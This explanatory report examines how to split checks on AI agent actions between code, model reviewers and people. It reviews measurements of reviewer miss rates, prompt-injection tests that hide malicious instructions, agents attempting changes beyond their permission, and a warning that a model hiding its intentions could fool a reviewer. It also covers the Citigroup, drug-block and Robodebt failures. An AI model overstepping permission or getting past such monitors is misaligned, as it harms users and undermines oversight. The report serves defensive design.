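In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests of this kind in April. They wrote 128 instructions such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" and placed similar jobs belonging to other people beside the right one. The agent attempted 142 changes that went beyond its permission, and auto mode allowed 115 (81%). The model reviewer missed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones.

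The other 51 misses were edits to project files, which the fixed rules allow without review. In these tests the project files held the live list of jobs and stored data, so deleting a line could mean deleting the job or data itself. The rule depends on a developer being able to inspect an edit and undo it in time, which wasn't possible here. This is over-claiming in the coded part of the system, so improving the model reviewer wouldn't help.

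Ji and colleagues say their 81% shouldn't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately put right and wrong targets side by side. They also used artificial systems and only one agent model, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. Their result is still a fair warning for an airline, where a customer may well hold two bookings to the same city.

### Whose words count as permission

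Auto mode treats the user as the person with authority, which makes sense when developers work on their own projects. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many unnecessary actions various defences would allow if an agent proposed them. When the researchers put the instruction for an action into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented.

At an airline, the user is the customer. Ana can agree to give up her seat, but she can't authorise the airline to pay her $240. A reviewer copied from a coding tool could treat her demand as consent to the payment. The airline would have to specify whose agreement each action needs, and use its own records to establish whether it has agreed.

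### Facts supplied by code

At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer lacked context. Missing context is easier to fix. By August 2026, Anthropic was using code to look up certain facts for the reviewer. It checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there, and what unsaved work exists before the agent runs a command that could discard it.

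Anthropic also added categories of action that the reviewer should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer then doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which is where it is weakest. But a model still has to recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories, so this kind of "hard deny" is not a deterministic gate.

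Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the reviewer with attacks before and after these changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial and more malicious than ordinary agent mistakes, so neither miss rate applies to normal use.

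*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test that shows how much facts can matter to a model reviewer. Its system, CAPER, first runs each command in a sandbox and records which files changed and what the command tried to send. A model then reads this record and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

They built 102 pairs of coding tasks. Both tasks in a pair had the same request and the same command, but in one of them the command ran a tool that secretly destroyed a protected file. Here is how one model reviewer did with different information:

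| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Also a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Also the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the reviewer could prevent harm only by also blocking most harmless commands. Giving it a prediction of the effects made it safer but no better at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. In the same test, 62.7% of dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced auto mode's reviewer. The 62.7% figure may not apply to Anthropic's shipped product, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's reviewer on an OpenAI model.

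CAPER can undo changes only inside its sandbox, and an airline can't pay a real refund as a test. But the airline can calculate the result of a change without saving it. The reviewer would then see "cancels Lisbon, 14 June; keeps Lisbon, 9 May; pays $240" instead of a ticket number beside Ana's request.

A language model reviewer can make wrong decisions when it isn't given the relevant facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) put model-based gates in front of airline and retail agents, but the gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they were given left out the order's status and the customer's login.

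### Harm in real sessions

Tests with planted or artificial actions can't show how often a reviewer prevents harm in ordinary work. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. The grading model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

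Besides users choosing their own mode, another problem with the comparison is that these are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, then out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode look worse. Nothing suggests that the flagging rates differed this much, but without knowing them, the result is only mild evidence that auto mode is safer.

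### Codex Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, while a second model reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. In the paper's illustrative snapshot from inside the company, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so people were interrupted three times instead of 720.

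An approval rate of 99% is weak evidence of how carefully a model or a person reviews actions. On artificial tests, the model reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions, where an agent does more than its user wanted. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say many of those extra misses weren't serious. They also found cases in which text misled the reviewer into approving a command, and they don't expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

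Codex's reviewer can read tool results, which auto mode's reviewer can't. This lets Codex's reviewer check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to anything an attacker has written in those results. When Anthropic gave its reviewer tool results and the agent's messages, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a test that settles which design is better.

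OpenAI handles consent more narrowly. If the reviewer rejects an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then receives the approval, but can still reject the action if the policy doesn't let users override that category of action. A general request like "clean up the PR" can't count as approval.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Claude models with no reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol with full access succeeded 19.03% of the time, so Auto-review and its sandbox stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have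 worked. The test is therefore better evidence about the agents than about their reviewers. It also left out both companies' browser protections, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

### One question inside a fixed policy

Both of these reviewers answer a broad question, roughly "should this action go ahead?" Sapien, the policy engine that keeps a record of earlier steps, uses a model for a much narrower one. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a file and email the summary to Alice. Code checks that the agent has read the file and that it sends one email, to Alice's address. A model then receives only the file and the summary, and answers yes or no to whether the summary is faithful to the file.

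Sapien permits an action only if the code allows it and the model approves it, so the model can't permit anything the code forbids. An attacker who fools the model can get a misleading summary sent to Alice, but can't send the file to anyone else. In auto mode, by contrast, a fooled reviewer can let through almost any action that the fixed rules leave to it.

Tiffany and colleagues calculated that if an attacker controlled the agent and every such model check wrongly returned "yes", Sapien's policies would still rule out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo and 62–85% on a benchmark of longer tasks. More than four-fifths of the remaining attacks on each benchmark depended on meaning, such as what a message said. The model's answer matters most for these attacks, because code can't stop them and nothing else can catch the model's mistakes.

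The narrow design also has drawbacks. A model can still wrongly reject an action. For example, one check blocked a change to a user's rent "standing order" because the records listed it as a one-time payment. Somebody also has to write the fixed policy around the question. In Sapien, a model writes one for each task, and a vague request leads to a loose policy. If the inbox has two people called Bob, the policy for "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either.

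An airline has an easier time because its agent does the same few jobs every day. For the compensation rule, code could check that a flight on the customer's own booking was delayed or cancelled, that the payment is a fixed amount, and that the customer hasn't already been paid for the same disruption. The model would read the conversation and decide only whether the customer asked for compensation before the agent mentioned it. If it wrongly answers "yes", a customer whose flight was delayed or cancelled gets a standard certificate she hadn't asked for. The airline can estimate the cost of these errors and decide whether it needs a person to review the model's answers.

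The same arrangement wouldn't make a model fit to decide hardship claims. The question "is this hardship similar to a death in the family?" is short, but the answer largely decides the claim, and the code around it only limits the amount.

### Errors that the agent and its reviewer share

A second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the airline's agent makes 80 bad refund requests a day and its reviewer misses 17% of bad requests. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, about 14 bad refunds go out each day. If half of the bad requests come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, it misses all 40 of those and about seven of the others, so about 47 go out. The reviewer could still score well on a test made of other people's bad requests, because those may not involve the shared misreading.

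When Anthropic published error rates for auto mode's reviewer, the reviewer ran on a Claude model and checked Claude agents. Hiding the agent's messages stops the reviewer from adopting the agent's arguments, but two similarly trained models can still misread "sort out my booking" in the same way. Models may also favour outputs like their own, which *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) lists as a weakness of its use of Claude models to grade reviews written by Claude models.

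Im offers the closest evidence from an airline. People confirmed 11 conversations in which an agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking that the policy protected. A judge model from the same OpenAI family as the agents read the finished conversations and passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was shown. Showing it the policy didn't help. The strongest judge passed six without the policy and caught all 11 with it, but then it also failed most of the correct conversations.

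Those results don't show whether the judges failed because they shared errors or because they were weak, since the first judge was a small model and all the judges came from OpenAI. Asking the first judge again would mostly have repeated its mistakes, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice. A simple program caught all 11 cases by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one happened, but it needed the benchmark's answer key, which had also helped define those cases.

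Adding a reviewer from another developer may reduce shared errors, but it also adds that reviewer's own mistakes. Jing and colleagues had a Qwen model judge 1,215 access requests whose correct answers came from policy engines, and it wrongly approved one. When they also required approval from an OpenAI safety model, the pair rejected that request, but they also rejected 171 legitimate requests that the Qwen model had allowed. The policy engines are code and had already answered every request correctly, so using models for these decisions only added errors.

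Errors shared by the agent and its reviewer matter most when nobody can undo the action. Staff can move a passenger back if both misread a seat request, but if both misread a request to send $9,000 to a new account, the money may be gone before anyone looks. OpenAI also warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless to a reviewer.

For irreversible actions, the airline therefore needs at least one check that doesn't depend on a model's reading of the same text. This could be a limit enforced in code, a match with an account the customer registered earlier, or a confirmation from Ana, who knows which trip she meant. Tiffany and colleagues make the same separation. They use a separate step outside Sapien, after the policy check, to decide whether a large transfer needs a person's confirmation, because that depends on how reversible the transfer is and how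 much risk the user will accept.

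## Warnings, hard blocks and required sign-off in medicine, trading and public benefits

Hospitals, banks and welfare agencies were dividing checks between software and people long before AI agents existed. Some divided them badly, which led to a halted trial, two fines and a royal commission, so there are detailed public records of what went wrong.

### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and test results, and shows an alert if it finds a known conflict. The doctor can usually dismiss the alert by giving a reason, so the doctor still decides whether this patient should have the drug despite the conflict.

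Doctors dismiss most drug-interaction alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.6% of these alerts, depending on the study. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

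Like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, an override rate doesn't show whether the decisions were right, so many of the research teams had pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts and judge the overrides. For drug interactions, the share they judged appropriate ranged from 0% in one intensive-care study to 95%. The teams used different criteria and studied different wards, so the range is a poor guide to any particular hospital. Within a study, though, the judges agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97. Experts who have the chart and shared criteria can usually tell whether an override was appropriate, but the alert software has much less information.

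A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it, but the log would show an override. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding was "will monitor", and *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* notes that a doctor may order a heart tracing or stop one of the drugs after an override.

Removing unimportant alerts helps, but only up to a point. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary-care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the alerts had already been through such a screening. Doctors still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts over three years. Reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, 100 alerts would divide like this:

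| What the doctor did | Alerts | Effect of an absolute block instead |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the alert | 40 | No change |
| Overrode it appropriately | 41 | The patient doesn't get a suitable treatment |
| Overrode it inappropriately | 19 | The patient avoids a risky prescription |

A hard block on every alert would stop about two suitable prescriptions for every risky one. The real ratio is uncertain because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often.

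Some of these alerts should never have reached a doctor. Doctors often overrode them because the patient had already tolerated the drug combination. The hospital's own records often include earlier prescriptions, so code could find many of these patients and show a milder notice or none. Asking a doctor each time uses human judgment for a check that code could often do, and it gets doctors used to dismissing alerts.

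### A block on one drug combination

Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stricter check in a randomised trial published in 2010. Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole raises the risk of bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to either usual practice or a nearly absolute block on ordering the two drugs together. According to *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* in the International Business Times, a doctor who met the block had to phone the pharmacy to continue.

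The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| Group | Alerts | Drug not reordered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |
| Nearly absolute block | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because the block had delayed treatment for four patients. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of them came to harm.

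At the usual-practice rate, clinicians would have dropped the drug after about 26 of the 194 alerts, so the block probably changed about 85 more orders. The trial measured what doctors ordered but not how many patients bled, so we can't tell how much harm those changes prevented or whether that benefit outweighed the four delays. Some of the patients may have needed both drugs.

Code could detect that a patient on warfarin was about to get the antibiotic as well. A clinician had to judge whether she needed it anyway, and how soon, and the block withheld the drug until someone had made that judgment. The pharmacy could grant exceptions, but for at least four patients the process was too slow. A block with faster exceptions might have kept much of the benefit, but the trial didn't test one.

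An airline would make the same mistake if its agent held every unusual rebooking for review by a team that replies the next morning. For a customer whose connection leaves in forty minutes, the delay has the same effect as refusing the request.

Hospitals still largely decide for themselves which alerts a doctor can dismiss. Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm and using hard stops carefully. The decision becomes more urgent when an AI agent places drug orders, because the agent can instantly enter a reason such as "will monitor", and an alert that accepts any reason gives almost no protection against that. A hospital would have to prevent the agent from dismissing such alerts on its own. In the EU, the AI Act's oversight requirements will also apply to AI in regulated medical devices, but not until August 2028.

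### Fifty-eight million in the wrong box

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order form had separate boxes for the basket's value in dollars and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software built a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

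Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks. Together, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) trace the order almost minute by minute.

The trader checked the order's size before sending it. One field on the screen normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and moved on. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

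At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft warnings, which a trader can override. The window offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader overrode all the soft warnings without reading through them.

One of those warnings, which applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, covered exactly this kind of error. But it was at the bottom of the list, and because the price feed was down, it couldn't show the basket's total value, or "Wave notional". It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

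The software then displayed a final confirmation window. This one did show the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Here is what happened to the $444 billion:

| Outcome | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order-entry system stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
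| Automatic controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Already sold, in parts of 283 orders | | $1.4bn |

Code stopped $418 billion of the sales, none of which the dismissible warnings or the confirmation window had stopped. Part of the remainder went unsold only because the trading software was spreading the sales over the whole day.

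Two monitoring teams also missed the error. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its first email at 09:31. The trader had already cancelled the order at 09:10, after noticing a strange figure on a risk screen. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and regulators fined it a further £61.6 million for failings in its controls.

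### The limit that London didn't have

Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each share order within a basket but none on the total, so hundreds of orders could each pass and still add up to an absurd sum. Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the error.

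Comparing a total with a fixed maximum takes no judgment, so code should have enforced the limit instead of showing a warning that people could dismiss. Here, that mistake did far more harm than wasting a reviewer's time. An airline could make the same mistake by capping each refund at $500 but not capping the total. A faulty agent could then pay a thousand $400 refunds without being blocked.

A hard limit also lets through any error that falls below it. A $4 billion ceiling would have allowed an order almost 70 times larger than the trader intended. Citigroup therefore also cut its limit for a single share order from $2 billion to $250 million and added a hard block on orders that were large compared with the share's normal daily trading.

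Limits can also weaken without anyone deciding that they should. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price moved by a set percentage. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. In another system, traders changed a limit on order value 985 times in about a year without the required approval. A limit gives little protection if the person or AI agent it restrains can raise it.

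The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each control system separately and never following an order through all of them. Testing the pop-up window alone could confirm that it displayed every warning, but wouldn't show what a trader saw when the price feed failed and 711 warnings arrived at once.

### Automatic limits under the Market Access Rule

US regulators had already dealt with the choice between a warning and a block. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission published the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. The text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls reasonably designed to do the following before an order reaches the market:

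- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders of an inappropriate price or size, judged singly or over a short period
- reject orders that look like duplicates
- block trading by people who lack authorisation or face a restriction on that security

A broker whose software only warned about an order above its credit limit wouldn't meet the first requirement, because the rule requires the software to reject such orders.

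The rule contains no dollar figures. Each broker must use judgment to decide what limits are appropriate for its business and customers, and code then applies them to every order. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. This sign-off covers the design of the controls, not individual orders, which arrive too fast for anyone to read.

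These requirements apply regardless of who or what composed an order, so an AI agent's orders must pass the same limits. The broker must also keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who runs a trading agent can't take over enforcing the broker's credit limit, however good the customer's own checks are.

Citigroup's London business came under British rules, which are less specific about the mechanism. They require suitable trading thresholds and limits, and systems that prevent erroneous orders. The PRA applies these rules to order-entry software as well as to the trading algorithms behind it, so a British firm would need equivalent controls if an agent filled in the form.

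Such limits catch orders that are too large, too frequent or repeated. They would let through a modest order for the wrong company, much as the airline's gates let through the cancellation of Ana's June trip when she meant the one in May.

### Robodebt

Australia calculates many welfare payments each fortnight from what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but the tax office holds earnings for the whole year. Between 2015 and 2019, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt used the yearly figures to look for overpayments. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that an automated system spread each person's yearly earnings evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported for each one.

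An invented example shows the problem. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and claims support for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose the full payment is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. For fortnightly earnings of *x*, she is entitled to

B(*x*) = max(0, 600 − 0.5 × max(0, *x* − 100)).

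While Mia was out of work, she was entitled to B(0) = A$600 a fortnight, and she received it. But averaging her A$26,000 of earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and B(1,000) is only A$150. The averaged calculation therefore wrongly shows an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work, and Mia gets a demand for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

The arithmetic and the tax record are correct, but the calculation wrongly assumes that Mia earned the same amount every fortnight. According to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission that later investigated the scheme. Whiteford found that almost nobody who received income had completely stable earnings, and that many people received support for only part of the year. Averaging was therefore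 wrong for the typical recipient.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on income averaging. The royal commission's final report found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income-calculation provisions of the Social Security Act, according to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

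Robodebt is a clear case of over-claiming, even though a person's earnings in a given fortnight are a matter of fact that a full set of payslips would settle. The tax office's record was reliable and recipients could not alter it, but it showed annual income, not fortnightly earnings. When payslips were missing, someone had to weigh the remaining evidence, such as bank statements and the person's own account, and decide whether it established a debt. Robodebt replaced that judgment by dividing annual income by 26. In her preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

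An airline's AI agent could go wrong in the same way. If the booking system records only that a customer checked in, a programmer might treat check-in as proof that she flew. The code would then deny refunds to everyone who checked in online but missed the flight.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that when an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation of the process, and outside experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems. It recommended that agencies not start or continue recovering a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery.

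The Australian Government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 recommendations that it counted. Acceptance doesn't make a recommendation law, but the Social Security Act's method of calculating income was binding throughout. An agency that hands the calculation to an AI agent is still bound by that method.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both require human involvement in some automated decisions.

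Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to competent people. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes that duty as a natural extension of existing data-protection and employment law.

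Article 14 generally allows an organisation to automate individual decisions in high-risk systems, provided the people in charge can follow what the system is doing and intervene. A list of 711 warnings with a single button to dismiss them would be hard to defend as effective oversight. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

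No court has had to decide such a case, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then. As of December 2026, the dates are:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits | From 2 December 2027 |
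| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

These rules don't exempt AI agents. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in its list of technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that decides who gets welfare payments would be high-risk, while one that cancels flights and pays refunds probably wouldn't.

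Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right applies whatever technology produces the decision. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

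The word "automated" covers a two-line rule as well as a language model, so a deterministic gate can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A demand that someone repay thousands of dollars in benefits plainly has legal effects, but an airline's refusal of a $240 refund may not be significant enough to count.

"Solely" is harder to interpret, because an organisation could add an employee who approves everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person signs off on it.

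The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states no longer included the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that negotiations on the final law were still to come, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

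### Why the remedies don't transfer

The remedy for one of these failures would have made another worse. Citigroup needed an absolute limit, because no legitimate basket on that desk was worth $444 billion. A quick exception would have been useless there, because the trader took the quickest option on the screen. In Philadelphia, the absolute limit needed a quick exception, because some patients had good reason to take both drugs. Robodebt's calculation used the wrong fact, so neither a firmer block nor a faster exception would have corrected it.

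The failures also lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Case | Misplaced check | Who bore the direct cost | Time until it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | A fixed limit left to dismissible warnings | Mainly the bank | 14 minutes |
| Drug-combination trial | A block without a quick enough exception | Patients | Six months |
| Robodebt | A judgment about evidence replaced by a formula | Welfare recipients | More than four years |

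Speed explains part of the difference, since a $444 billion order disturbs a market at once. It also mattered who bore the harm and who was monitoring for errors. Citigroup's own money was at risk, and its trader could see an unexpected position growing rapidly on screen. The Philadelphia patients had an ethics board that could stop the trial. People who received Robodebt demands had to dispute them individually with an agency whose scheme was meant to recover money, and each wrong demand looked like money recovered.

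An airline's refund gate creates an incentive similar to the one in Robodebt. The airline loses money when the gate wrongly pays a refund and keeps money when the gate wrongly refuses one, so it has much less reason to look for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments.

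## Deciding which actions go to code, a model or a person

An airline can put every action its agent requests through the same four steps to decide whether code, a model or a person should check it. The order matters because each step leaves fewer actions for the more expensive checks that follow.

1. Block what the agent may never do, such as raising its own refund limit or deleting booking records. No later step can lift the block.
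2. Let code settle every condition it can. If the action breaks a coded rule, the gate refuses it. If it passes and no condition needs judgment, it goes ahead.
3. Let the action go ahead with a record if the airline can reverse it and its effects stay inside systems the airline controls.
4. Send whatever is left to a model or a person, depending on how much a wrong decision could cost and how much judgment it takes.

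*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order, in which the system checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends the remaining actions to a person. A prohibition therefore overrides any permission, as in Cedar.

Here is how some of the airline agent's requests would come out:

| Request | Step that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the agent's own refund limit | 1 | Blocked |
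| Refund a partly flown ticket | 2 | Refused |
| Refund an unused refundable ticket to the original card after the customer presses "confirm" | 2 | Paid |
| Move a customer who asked for "somewhere quieter" to another free seat | 3 | Done, with a record |
| Issue a standard delay certificate after an ambiguous complaint | 4 | A model decides whether the customer asked |
| Refund a customer who lost a job | 4 | A person decides |

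A single request can need more than one kind of check. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code first reports any violations the records establish, and a model then answers predetermined questions about the rest. For the hardship refund, the agent can do most of the preparation. AWS describes a claims system in which the agent gathers the evidence, calculates eligibility and drafts a decision. One Cedar policy lets routine cases through and holds exceptions for a person.

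### What counts as reversible

The third step depends on knowing which actions the airline can really undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a default policy. Applied to the airline, they would look roughly like this:

| Class | Meaning | Default | Airline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Look up flight times |
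| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state can come back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Change a seat |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Pay a refund to the wrong account |
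| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | Email passport details to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if the system saved the earlier state in full, the agent has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An undo button doesn't guarantee these conditions. Cancelling a booking, for example, can fail the last one within minutes because another customer may buy the seat.

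Restoring the earlier state can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then changed a different paragraph and restored the saved copy. This erased the later change in all four test files. An airline would have the same problem if it restored Ana's booking from last night's backup and lost the wheelchair request she added this morning.

Recovery gets harder when another company is involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own. If the agent books a seat on a partner airline, getting the money back requires the partner's cooperation or a contract dispute.

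People can disagree about an action's class. When Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft list the project had already published, and 67 were stricter. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The airline should therefore write down its reason for each class so someone can check it.

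Sorting actions by reversibility won't necessarily reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. Their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The gate required approval for every R2 action, so a pre-approved budget might have removed some of those requests. For example, the airline could let the agent make seat changes without asking each time until their total cost reached $500 a day.

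Irreversible actions may be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a model classified the calls, and nearly half of them were for software engineering. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which an airline's agent might do routinely.

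### Why code should set the risk class

Each request must be classified before the program can route it. A model could read the request and estimate the risk, but AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. An attacker who can add to that content could cause the model to label a dangerous action as low-risk.

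Suppose a customer uploads a letter that says "routine correction, already approved by the refunds team", and the agent then requests a $9,000 payment to a new account. If a model classifies the request, the letter may keep it from reaching any reviewer. Fixed code would check only the amount and the age of the account, which the letter can't change.

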